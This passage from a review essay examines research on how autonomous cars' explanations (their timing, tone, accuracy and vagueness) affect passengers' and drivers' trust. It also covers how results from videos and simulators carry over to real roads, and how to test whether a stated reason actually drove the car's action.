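| Timing | Before the car brakes | While it brakes or afterwards |
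| Medium | Spoken | Shown on a display |
| Tone | Neutral: "Braking for a pedestrian" | Comforting: "Braking for a pedestrian. Don't worry, you are safe" |

In *Why Not Explain?*, Omeiza, Kollnig and colleagues (2021) tested several types of driving explanation on 101 people. Explanations that gave causes improved people's understanding and helped them assess the car's driving better. But the house-price experiment suggested that better performance on a task doesn't guarantee more trust.

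Evidence on the timing of explanations comes mainly from drivers. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested 32 people in a driving simulator with an explanation before the car acted, one afterwards, or none. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, report that explanations before the action increased trust more than explanations after it. Evidence on whether explanations increase drivers' trust at all is mixed. *Look Who's Talking Now* cites two studies in which explanations promoted trust in the car or a preference for it, and two in which they didn't.

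The advantage of an early explanation probably can't extend to emergencies. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" takes almost three seconds to say. A car braking hard from 30 miles an hour on a dry road stops in about two. If the car finished the sentence before braking, it would first travel more than 35 metres towards the pedestrian. A car can announce a lane change in advance, but in an emergency a full explanation arrives during or after the event, and only something as short as "Pedestrian!" could arrive sooner.

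A display can present more information in less time, but only if the passenger is looking at it. Hong, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Enhancing passenger-vehicle interaction through multimodal explanation for unexpected behaviors*, concluded that the benefits of explaining a fully autonomous car's unexpected behavior depend on whether the passenger is busy with something else. They divided 70 people in a simulator into eight groups, according to whether participants had another task, whether they saw a text explanation, and whether they heard a spoken explanation or only a sound. With about nine people each, the groups were too small to show reliably which medium suits which passenger.

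Passengers may benefit from a display even if it doesn't give reasons for what the car does. *What and When to Explain?* reports a study in real vehicles, with images overlaid on the passengers' view. Showing passengers what the car had detected, even without giving causes, improved their trust and sense of safety without adding mental effort. With such a display, the man could see an outline around the pedestrian and work out why the car had braked. The study also compared constant explanations with explanations given only in risky situations, which seem most promising for passengers who feel overwhelmed.

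Zhang, Yang and Robert (2021), in *From the Head or the Heart?*, argue that research on driving explanations has neglected the difference between cognitive and affective trust. Cognitive trust is based on a reasoned view of what the car can do, and affective trust on feeling secure. A comforting tone could increase affective trust without giving the passenger any new evidence about what the car can do.

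### The reversal at high perceived risk

*Effects of explanation types and perceived risk on trust in autonomous vehicles* (Ha et al., 2020) provides the most direct evidence from driving for the critics' argument. Ha and colleagues compared no explanation, a simple explanation, and an "attributional" explanation, which attributes the car's action to a cause, in four driving situations with different levels of risk.

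The effect of explanation type on trust depended on how risky the situation seemed. Attributional explanations produced the highest trust when perceived risk was low and the lowest when it was high, while giving no explanation showed the opposite pattern. A company that tested its explanations only in calm traffic would therefore choose the type that passengers trust least when they perceive high risk.

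This reversal is clearer than any found in the experiments that raised the stakes of artificial tasks. It would support the critics' claim that a low-stakes study can produce the wrong ranking of explanations, not just the wrong effect sizes.

However, the practical importance of the reversal depends on the size of the differences in trust, and Tanevska and colleagues report only the order of the conditions. In a hypothetical example, average trust in calm traffic is 3.0 out of 5 without an explanation and 3.6 when the car gives the cause. In an emergency, trust without an explanation is again 3.0. If giving the cause lowers it to 2.9, the explanation does almost no harm, and a company could keep the same message everywhere. If giving the cause lowers it to 2.4, the harm in an emergency is as large as the benefit in calm traffic. The order reverses in both cases, and a statistical test could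 find in both that the effect of explanations depends on risk.

The experiment also varied how dangerous a situation seemed without changing what participants could lose. Driving situations that differ in risk usually also differ in how suddenly the car moves and how obvious the reason for the movement is. The experiment used only four situations, so one unusual situation could account for much of the pattern.

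### What could produce the reversal

An explanation may reveal a danger the passenger hadn't noticed. A passenger looking at his phone may feel the car brake but realise that it nearly hit someone only when he hears that a pedestrian is crossing. In calm traffic, an explanation such as "Slowing for a red light" replaces a vague worry with an ordinary reason. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Zakarian, Yang and Zhou, 2025) tests a related idea with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of perceived risk on trust passes through people's emotions. If perceived risk lowers trust by making people afraid, an explanation that makes danger more vivid could lower trust even though the car did everything right.

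Conversely, an explanation may add nothing because the danger was obvious. A passenger who saw the pedestrian knows why the car braked. He may take silence as a sign that the car handled the event routinely, as he would with a taxi driver who brakes and drives on without a word. A spoken explanation may then sound like an excuse.

Researchers could test these two accounts against each other by recording where passengers were looking when the car began to brake. If the explanation lowers trust by revealing danger, it should do so mainly among passengers who were looking away, but if it lowers trust because it is redundant, it should do so mainly among those who saw the pedestrian.

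Length is a third possible cause. A frightened person has little attention to spare, and an attributional explanation takes longer to hear than a simple one. Koo and colleagues' drivers also had more negative feelings when they heard both kinds of information. If length is the problem, shortening the message to one word or delaying it until the car has stopped should remove most of the harm.

Finally, giving a cause draws attention to how the car works. "Braking because I detected a pedestrian" reminds the passenger that his safety depends on a computer detecting one. Citing Ha and colleagues' experiment, Jin and colleagues suggest that purely factual explanations may reveal a system's limitations or fail to calm people under stress. In calm traffic, the same sentence may impress a passenger, because he has no reason to imagine what would have happened if the detection had failed.

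### A test with comforting explanations

Jin and colleagues designed an experiment that could have shown whether the reversal holds. They randomly assigned 270 people to watch a car either follow another vehicle, change lanes or brake in an emergency. Participants watched first-person videos of 15 to 25 seconds online and, like passengers, had no controls. Each person saw the same scene with three kinds of message. The "no explanation" version gave only the car's status or decision. The rational version added the reason in neutral language, and the affective version gave the same information as the rational one with soothing and sympathetic phrases.

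Both kinds of reason reduced perceived risk compared with the first version, by 0.25 points out of 5 for rational messages and 0.34 for affective ones. The difference between the two was not significant. Both also increased trust, although message style accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust ratings. The comforting phrases had a clearer effect on emotions, which were 0.18 points more positive than with the rational message.

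The effect of the messages on trust did not depend significantly on the driving scene (p = 0.76). But people did not perceive the emergency braking as any riskier than following another car (p = 0.91). Jin and colleagues suggest that video can't reproduce real urgency. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations lower trust when perceived risk is high, as the reversal implies.

The comparison also leaves out silence, which produced the most trust in Ha and colleagues' high-risk situations. A message such as "Emergency braking" gives no reason but still tells the passenger what the car is doing. Jin and colleagues' results therefore bear mainly on whether to add a reason to a message the passenger will hear anyway.

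Their statistical analysis may also have been too insensitive to detect a modest interaction. Each participant gave three ratings, but the analysis treats the 810 ratings as if they came from 810 people. Some people trust every car more than others do, and the analysis counts those personal differences as noise, which makes differences between messages harder to detect.

Two other results are reasons for caution about what the ratings mean. Satisfaction with the explanation did not depend on the kind of message, even though one kind contained no reason. The messages that increased trust also did not measurably increase people's intention to use such a car, which is a problem if trust matters because it leads people to ride again.

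### More information for drivers in an unexpected scene

Tanevska and colleagues obtained a result that seems to go against the reversal, but for drivers rather than passengers. Their 206 participants, all licensed drivers, imagined themselves at the wheel and looked at computer-generated still images with a short narration. Half saw a display with only navigation and speed. The other half also saw the data the car was using and the action it recommended.

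In one story, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway, and the autonomous car then braked hard. In another, the autonomous car slowed to 20 kilometres an hour on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and a school later came into view from behind some trees. After each of a story's three scenes, participants chose statements about trust, such as "I feel that the car is reliable", and said what they would do.

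On the motorway, people with the detailed display reported more trust than people with the simple one when the other car cut in and when their own car braked. In the suburbs, they reported more trust only in the scene where the car slowed down for no apparent reason. The effects were small. At the moment of the dangerous merge, the effect size was 0.20, meaning that a randomly chosen person with the detailed display had about a 60% chance of reporting more trust than one with the simple display (counting ties as half), compared with 50% if there were no effect.

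Extra information helped in the riskiest scene, where Ha and colleagues' results suggest it would do harm. But participants were looking at a still image and could read for as long as they liked, so the experiment would not show whether explanations fail in emergencies because people can't take them in quickly enough. Drivers can also use the information to decide whether to take over, while a passenger might just find it alarming.

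Participants who reported more trust on the motorway didn't leave more of the driving to the car. Tanevska and colleagues scored each person's chosen action by how much control it left to the car, from taking over completely to checking a phone. The detailed display made no significant difference to this choice in any motorway scene, but it did in the suburbs when the car slowed down. People with the simple display were more inclined to take back control at that point. A driver who can't see why the car is doing something may suspect a fault, and the information about the school removed that suspicion.

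### When the car drives well and explains badly

A passenger usually can't tell whether a driving decision was right, but may notice that the explanation is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues studied this with 232 people, mostly young adults, who watched videos as passengers in an autonomous car. The car always drove correctly, in scenes such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or another car running a red light. Each person watched nine scenes and saw each one with three different explanations. The researchers then removed three flawed scenes, which left 24 for the analysis and fewer than nine for some people.

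When a car braked for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." A third version, that the car was merging right for a cyclist, was wrong about both.

| Average rating | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
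| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the car's driving fell by about 1.5 points when only the stated reason was wrong, even though the driving was identical. This loss of confidence can be sensible, though Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising. A passenger who hears that the car has braked for a cyclist, and then sees a pedestrian, has some evidence that the car confuses the two and may misjudge how fast one of them will move. That inference fails if a separate program wrote the explanation and the driving system had identified the pedestrian correctly. Whether the passenger should lose trust therefore depends on how faithfully the explanation reflects the driving system's actual reasons, which he can't know.

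When the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident, confidence fell by about 0.45 points beyond the drop from the error itself. If the car announces that it is merging right, the passenger imagines it doing so, and the mistake is far more frightening when the right lane is occupied than when it is empty.

The design probably exaggerates these effects. Participants saw the same scene with correct and incorrect explanations, so they could easily tell what the researchers were varying. A real passenger hears one explanation per event and may be looking at a phone, so he might never notice the error. But participants weren't physically at risk, and a passenger who has just jerked against a seat belt might judge a wrong explanation more harshly.

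Kaufman and colleagues also asked people how risky and how difficult each scene would be in the real world. Comfort was about 0.43 points lower for each additional point of potential harm on a scale from 0 to 10. For a given level of harm, people were more willing to rely on the car when driving was more difficult, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. In a car without controls, passengers can act on these preferences only by declining the ride.

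Unexpectedly, the gap in comfort between correct and wrong reasons was smaller in more dangerous scenes. The gap averaged about 1.1 points and narrowed by 0.43 points for each additional point of harm. In a dangerous scene, people may care mostly that the car braked, and less about whether it named a pedestrian or a cyclist. Ha and colleagues also found that a correct reason brought less benefit as the situation became more dangerous, but they compared it with silence rather than a wrong reason, so the two experiments measured different effects.

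This finding is also less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. Harm varied only between the 24 scenes, and the scenes also differed in how easily a viewer could spot the wrong word. The statistical model Kaufman and colleagues describe doesn't allow for an error affecting viewers more in some scenes than in others.

### When a vague explanation hides the errors

A car can avoid naming the wrong thing by giving a vague explanation. "Stopping for a road user" is true whether the person in the road is walking or cycling, even if the car can't distinguish the two. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, investigated how such vague explanations affect passengers.

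In one study, 39 people used a simulator with a virtual reality headset. Each took three autonomous rides of about four minutes, in varying order. They rode as passengers, sitting behind a steering wheel but unable to take over. On one ride, a voice gave only vague explanations, calling pedestrians "road users" and everything from bicycles to cars "vehicles". On the other two, the explanations were specific. One of these rides had one wrong explanation out of 22, such as "van" for a car, and the other had 12 wrong out of 24, including a green traffic light described as switched off. All three cars obeyed the rules and avoided collisions.

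During each ride, participants could press a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. After the ride, they rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
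| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

In the study by Omeiza and colleagues, passengers felt less safe when they heard many wrong explanations. They were also significantly more anxious on that ride than on either of the others. The abstract also says that passengers felt safer with specific explanations when errors were rare than with vague ones that hid errors. The figures don't support this, because the safety ratings for those two rides, 4.93 and 4.89, were nearly the same and the difference was not significant.

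People in the experiment felt as safe with vague explanations as with accurate ones, so it doesn't show that passengers prefer detail. This is also why vague explanations can be dangerous. A car that misidentifies half of what it detects can give the same vague explanations as one that rarely makes a mistake, so passengers can't tell from the explanations which kind of car they are in.

Wrong explanations affected one participant's behaviour as well as the ratings. During the ride with frequent errors, this participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking that the car was making the right decision. Another became slightly anxious when the voice mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, but still felt safe in the car. Omeiza and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes, but found no significant link between where participants looked and how anxious they felt.

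Every ride included explanations, so the results can't show whether vague explanations reassure people more than no explanation. The experiment also didn't vary how dangerous the traffic was, so the results can't show whether the man on his phone would prefer a vague message in an emergency and a specific one on a quiet street.

### Reassurance and accuracy

There is a reasonable case for not telling passengers about a vehicle's minor recognition errors. Mistaking a van for a bus is often harmless, and passengers who hear about the mistake can't correct it and only become anxious. If anxiety leads them to drive themselves next time, and they drive worse than the vehicle, the honest explanation has made them less safe. Omeiza and colleagues point out that information about such errors is more useful to engineers and remote operators, who can act on it.

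But passengers can help detect faults if they hear specific explanations. Suppose a company runs 100 cars, 10 of which have a defect that makes them misidentify half of what they see. Each car makes 20 trips a day, and passengers press a button as often as participants did in the simulator. With specific explanations, each defective car produces about 98 presses a day and each of the others about 33, so the company can quickly find the defective cars. With vague explanations, passengers hear nothing that reveals the defect, so they have no reason to press more often in the defective cars. Real passengers would press less often than participants who were asked to, but they could still press more often in the defective cars when explanations are specific.

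Comforting language raises a similar problem. The man could hear "Don't worry, you are safe" after the car detects the pedestrian early and brakes smoothly, or after it detects her late and misses her by luck. If the sentence reassures him equally in both cases, it can't help him tell whether the car drove well. Jin and colleagues couldn't test this, because their experiment didn't include a car that drove badly.

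A better test of an explanation would compare a working car with a defective one and measure how much more people trust the working one. In Omeiza and colleagues' experiment, passengers' feeling of safety differed by 1.07 points between the two rides with specific explanations. With identical vague explanations, the difference should be close to zero. But a large difference is useful only if misidentifying objects predicts bad driving. In that experiment, the passengers who felt less safe had noticed a real fault in the car's perception, but every car drove equally well.

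Whether a general message is acceptable therefore depends on what it leaves out. "Stopping for a road user" omits only a detail if the car braked in good time and would have done the same for a cyclist. If the car braked late because it failed to recognise a pedestrian, the same message hides a failure that could reasonably stop the man from booking another ride. He can't tell from the back seat which of these happened, so someone with access to the car's records has to check that the reassurance is justified.

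## From videos and simulators to real roads

Only one of the passenger experiments described so far, the one that overlaid images on the passengers' view, took place in real vehicles. Participants in the others risked nothing worse than a fright or motion sickness. Robotaxi passengers can be injured, so it matters how well results from these safer settings apply to them.

### What each setting puts at risk

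| Setting | What the participant can lose | What researchers can measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | Time | Judgments of a scene and a display, made at leisure | Motion, surprise, time pressure |
| Online video | Time, perhaps a moment's calm | Reactions to events as they unfold, including staged errors | The feel of braking, choices with consequences |
| Simulator | Comfort | Gaze, button presses, takeovers, responses to staged danger | Any chance of injury |
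| Test track | A small chance of injury | Responses to real braking and staged hazards | Ordinary traffic, a reason to travel |
| Public road with a hidden human driver | As much as in a taxi | What people do on a ride and when they want explanations | The automated system's own failures, travelling alone |
| Paid robotaxi ride | Health, money, an appointment | Habits, and whether people ride again | Staged danger, people who refuse to ride |

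The table ranks settings by actual danger, but trust depends on the danger people perceive. Someone in a virtual reality headset who sees a child run into the road may be more frightened than someone in a real car on an empty street. A passenger in a car with a hidden human driver may think a computer is driving, and so feel at greater risk than he is. A regular robotaxi customer is at real risk on every ride but may have stopped thinking about it.

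Moving a study to the road also changes several things at once. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, lists factors that earlier studies found to affect how people judge a car's explanations, including perceived risk, timing, correctness and driving difficulty. If an explanation raised trust in an online video but not in a car, researchers would have trouble telling which of these factors was responsible.

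### The moments that ethics rules remove

Researchers can simulate any accident, but they may not be allowed to show it to participants. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) wanted cars to choose routes that their drivers would be comfortable with, so they needed to know how trust changes during a drive. They showed 100 crowd workers simulated videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Participants imagined being the driver and said whether they would take over. They then watched the car or the driver deal with the situation and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Each person did this nine times.

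Ethics rules kept crashes and near-crashes out of Sheng and colleagues' videos because they might upset people, so the car always coped. One of the videos that Scharowski and colleagues used to test trust questionnaires did show a car that didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Sheng and colleagues' mathematical model of trust has a variable for whether the car succeeds or fails, but their data contain only successes and takeovers. A company deciding what its cars should tell passengers after a near miss would most need to know how far trust falls and how long it takes to recover, and these data can't be used to estimate either.

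The model also needs a number for how bad a failure would be. It sets the probability that a person leaves the car in control at

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = b × gain + (1 − b) × loss

and b is the person's belief that the car will cope. For a pedestrian, Sheng and colleagues set the gain at 3 and the loss at −9. For someone who is 90% sure of the car, x is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the probability of leaving it in control is 86%. If the loss were −90, x would be −6.3 and the probability would be about 0.2%.

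Sheng and colleagues assigned −9 to hitting a pedestrian and −6 to hitting an obstacle, because hitting a pedestrian is worse. But no participant could hit anyone, so we can't tell from the videos what number would describe a driver on a real street.

The researchers then put 22 other people in a simulator that tilts and rotates to imitate a moving car. As expected from the online answers, they took over most often for the pedestrian and less often for the obstacle. None of them took over for the truck. This is some evidence that an online study can correctly rank situations by how often people will take over. But both settings were safe, and both used the same three incidents. Participants also only acted as drivers. Everyone in the simulator saw the same text naming the hazard, so the experiment did not test the effect of explanations.

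### Eighteen people and an imaginary seat

Some studies measure passengers' trust without giving anyone a ride. *To Explain or Not to Explain* asked 18 people, mostly college students, where they would sit in cars with and without explanations. Before answering, they watched 38 short clips on an online form and imagined being passengers. The clips came from dashboard cameras in cars with human drivers, and no explanations accompanied them. After each clip, participants ranked possible explanations.

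The study's evidence that explanations increase trust is therefore the reasons people gave for changing where they imagined sitting in a car, after imagining that it gave explanations. The study also had only 18 participants, so the 87.5% who moved because they didn't fully trust the car must be 7 people out of 8 or 14 out of 16. The 83.3% who felt relieved once the car gave explanations could be as few as 5 out of 6.

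Although 77.8% of participants expressed a low level of trust in autonomous vehicles, 72.2% rated the reliability of such vehicles' explanations in general above 5 out of 10. They had seen only explanations the researchers had written. These ratings may show that people like the idea of a car that explains itself, but passengers could quickly change their minds if a real car gave them wrong explanations.

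The study is better evidence about when people think they would want an explanation. Average ratings of how necessary an explanation was ranged from 2.27 to 8.22 out of 10 across the clips. Of all the event types, near-crashes correlated most strongly with these ratings, but the correlation was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

The researchers also concluded that people agree more in emergencies than in ordinary driving about whether an explanation is needed. They based this on the clip with the most disagreement, in which a car gradually sped up, and the clip with the least, in which a car braked suddenly. Any two clips differ in many ways, so the conclusion needs more support.

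Other researchers have nevertheless combined this result with evidence from real roads. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites it directly after *What and When to Explain?*, the experiment with overlaid images, as similar support for the view that people prefer explanations in risky situations. The two results may well agree, but this one comes from people filling in a form rather than people in moving cars.

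### Groups in a Tesla

Momen, de Visser and colleagues (2023), in *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, argue that simulators may not produce the reactions people have to real risk. They had groups of two or three ride in a 2017 Tesla Model X at the US Air Force Academy, with one randomly chosen member driving. The groups completed three loops of 12.8 miles on campus roads, using Autopilot as much as possible. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over.

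Sixty-five people in 24 groups took part, and the researchers analysed recordings from 18 of the groups. They found 97 conversations about the car or the drive. Risk came up in 56 of them, across 17 of the 18 groups. When another vehicle cut in, one driver thought, "I don't wanna die I don't want to hurt the car!"

Few people say this about an online loan task, so the participants evidently felt they had something to lose. But the study had no comparison group in a simulator or an ordinary car, so it can't show how much less fear people would have felt in a simulator. It also can't show how many of the remarks were due to the automation, since people also comment on sharp bends when a friend is driving.

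The most serious event was unplanned. A deer crossed the road while Autopilot was on, and the driver waited for the car to stop by itself. When it didn't, the driver took control at the last minute. The passengers were distressed, and one was still making sarcastic remarks about the driver later in the journey. Sheng and colleagues could not show their participants a near-crash even on a screen, while these passengers experienced something close to one. But the paper describes only one such event in detail, so we can't tell how a different display or message would have changed their reaction.

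Momen and colleagues did not vary explanations, but the Tesla's display showed some of what the car had detected, and people used it to judge the car. One driver noticed that a cyclist was missing from the display, worried that the car would not avoid him, and intervened. Information from a commercial car clearly changed someone's behaviour when a mistake could have killed a person. Momen and colleagues attribute nearly identical remarks about the cyclist to two groups, so it is safest to count them as one incident.

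The driver's caution was reasonable, but the driver could not know whether the car had missed the cyclist or had detected him but not displayed him. The same uncertainty arises when a car brakes correctly but gives the wrong reason. In a different group, a passenger heard a beep and couldn't tell whether the car had detected a deer or was responding to the driver's foot on the brake.

The drives also provide a small check on Tesla's claims. Momen and colleagues based their training video mainly on the company's own descriptions of Autopilot, which include lane-keeping. One driver let the car take a whole turn and reported that it "didn't quite stay in the lines". Several drivers were also confused about whether Autopilot was on. These are anecdotes about a 2017 car, so they are weak evidence of how newer systems drive.

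Most experiments leave out the influence of fellow passengers. In 17 groups, people worked out together what the car was doing, drawing on what they saw, relatives who owned a Tesla and, in one case, a podcast about Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix. A passenger in a shared car may hear a friend's explanation first and believe it instead of the system's, whereas a participant alone at a laptop has only the explanation on the screen.

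The people in the back seat seldom added information to these conversations. They were the closest to robotaxi passengers, since they had no controls and the poorest view of the display. They may have been calm, or they may have had no information to add. The study therefore provides the most evidence about the driver and the least about back-seat passengers, whose position everyone will share in fully autonomous cars.

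### Explanations on public roads

*What and When to Explain?* varied the explanations shown to passengers in real vehicles. A news item from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that ran the study with a Korean institute, describes seven display conditions. One type of display outlined the buses, bicycles and pedestrians that a program had detected. Another showed a heat map of dangerous areas, produced by a program trained on car crash data. A third combined the two. Passengers saw a display either all the time or only when there was a risk.

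According to MIT CSAIL, the outlines reduced anxiety and increased trust when passengers saw them continuously. The combined display also increased confidence in the car's decisions when it appeared only occasionally. Passengers may find a simple display easy to ignore in calm traffic, but a heat map of possible crashes hard to look at for a whole journey.

This is the most direct evidence that a display can increase passengers' trust on a real road. But *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* reports that the study used a "wizard", an experimenter who plays the part of the machine. If a person was driving, the programs behind the displays did not decide when to brake, so the displays could not have faithfully explained the car's driving, even if the outlines matched the street. Passengers trusted the car more because of the display, and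 would presumably have reacted the same way if the real driving system had been much worse at detecting pedestrians.

A later study, *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), investigated when passengers want an explanation. Twenty-nine people each rode for about half an hour along a 14.8-kilometre route of city streets and faster roads. A driver hidden behind a partition with a half-mirror drove the whole route. The researchers told participants that he was there to satisfy regulations and would drive only before and after the route, and nobody reported noticing otherwise. Participants could read, eat or use their phones, and said "now" whenever they wanted an explanation.

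The passengers asked for an explanation 4.5 times on average, or about once every seven minutes, but two never asked and one asked 19 times. Most of them would have heard far more explanations than they wanted if the car had explained every manoeuvre, and a few would have wondered what it was doing for much of the ride if it had explained nothing.

About half of the requests were only for what the car was doing. The rest were for both the action and the reason, and none were for the reason alone. Most of the experiments in the previous section tested whether adding a reason increases trust, but on this evidence, passengers in routine traffic often don't need one.

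Passengers most often asked about stopping (30% of requests about actions) and slowing down (23%). The route had many traffic lights, so these may simply have been the most frequent events. Passengers also spent 42% of the time on their phones. Someone reading a message feels the car stop and has to look up to find out why, whereas a person watching a video of the same street would see the light turn red.

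Kim and colleagues also trained programs to predict the requests from the car's movements and from physical signs such as the passenger's pulse. They counted the five seconds before and after each request as a moment when someone wanted an explanation. The best program identified about 74% of these moments, and about 76% of the moments it picked out were correct. It had no camera images of the road, so the result can't show whether movement matters more than what passengers see. But it does suggest that the car's movement, which an online video leaves out, helps determine when people want an explanation.

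None of these rides included a safety-critical event. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have felt safe because they knew someone could take over, even though they believed this person wasn't driving. Two experimenters were also in the car. The passengers were exposed to real traffic, but they may have perceived no more risk than in an ordinary taxi.

It is uncertain how much the hidden driver matters. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which passengers' perceptions and behaviour did not differ significantly between real automation and a hidden driver. This gives some support for using a hidden driver, but a non-significant difference does not establish that the two conditions are equivalent. It is also weak evidence about emergencies, when a passenger in a driverless car would know that nobody could help.

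### A hundred uneventful rides

Trust is hard to study in real danger because the events that matter most are rare and would be unethical to stage. Suppose a car brakes in an emergency once in every 500 rides. To detect a fairly small difference in trust between two explanations of the braking, researchers might need 200 passengers per explanation who have been through such an event, which would take 200,000 rides. By comparison, the 29 rides in Kim and colleagues' study took almost 15 hours of driving.

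A large robotaxi operator could run this comparison by randomly choosing which explanation each car gives, then recording who asks to get out, who contacts support and who books again. These decisions have real consequences, and the people making them chose to travel. However, the sample would leave out anyone too frightened to book a first ride, and an explanation might make the most difference to those people.

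The operator would also own the data, and it has a commercial interest in making passengers feel safe. If it reported that a new display increased repeat bookings by 10%, that would be evidence that passengers liked the display or the service, but it would not establish that the cars drove well enough to justify the extra bookings. To test that, independent researchers would need both the booking records and records of how the cars drove, including near misses that passengers never noticed.

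Passengers learn little about rare failures from their own rides. If a car crashed on 1% of its rides, an extremely dangerous rate, a passenger would have a 37% chance of taking 100 rides without a crash (0.99^100). After 100 safe rides, he can rule out only crash rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. Those rides alone don't justify an end to his worry, though published safety records might.

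Kim and colleagues warn that too much trust can make passengers complacent. A fully driverless car may still be limited to certain roads and weather, and passengers who think it can go anywhere may be unprepared for a flood or another unexpected hazard. They can't take the wheel, but they can put off a trip in a storm or leave the car when told to, and hundreds of calm rides would give them no practice at either.

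Explanations could help here because errors in detecting objects are probably far more common than crashes. A passenger who sees that the screen often misses cyclists learns something about the car before anyone gets hurt. The driver in the Tesla learned it from a single cyclist. But this works only if the passenger looks at the screen and the screen shows what the driving system detected. Passengers look less as they get used to the car, and no study of passengers can show whether the screen matches what the system detected.

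### Whether the stated reason moved the car

The way developers train programs to explain a car's actions in sentences gives reason for caution. For *To Explain or Not to Explain*, five annotators aged 18 to 25 watched 1,103 clips of human drivers braking and wrote an explanation for each in the first person, as if the car were speaking. In a collection like this, "I'll slow down because the traffic light is broken" is an onlooker's guess about why a human driver slowed down.

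A program trained on these sentences learns to give the reason a sensible observer would give. This will often be the true reason, because people and cars brake for many of the same things, but the training doesn't require the program's explanation to match the calculation that made the car brake. Passengers most want an explanation when the car does something no sensible driver would do, and the explanations are likely to be least reliable then.

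Kim and colleagues describe newer systems that use large language models both to explain traffic and to help make driving decisions. As with a chatbot that explains its answers, the explanation may not describe what led to the action. Kim and colleagues also note that many of these models describe the traffic without giving a cause for a particular manoeuvre. "There is a pedestrian on the crossing" can be accurate even if the car stopped for something else.

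Developers can test a stated reason by changing the scene and running the driving system again. Suppose a car stops at a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road, and it announces that it is stopping for the pedestrian. They replay the recording with the pedestrian removed, and the car stops again. This doesn't prove that the reason was false, because the red light may have been enough by itself. They therefore also need a version with the pedestrian and a green light:

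| Scene | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and red light | Stops | Stops |
| Red light only | Stops | Stops |
| Pedestrian and green light | Stops | Drives on |
| Green light only | Drives on | Drives on |

In this invented example, car A's explanation is defensible because the pedestrian alone is enough to make it stop. Car B would have hit her if the light had been green. Both cars behaved identically and gave the same explanation, so their passengers would have had the same grounds for trust.

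Researchers can run this test without putting anyone in danger, and the result does not depend on how a participant feels. They can therefore use simulation to study whether an explanation is faithful, provided that the edited scenes are realistic and the company gives them access to the driving system. Passengers can't run this test, because they see only the scene that happened.
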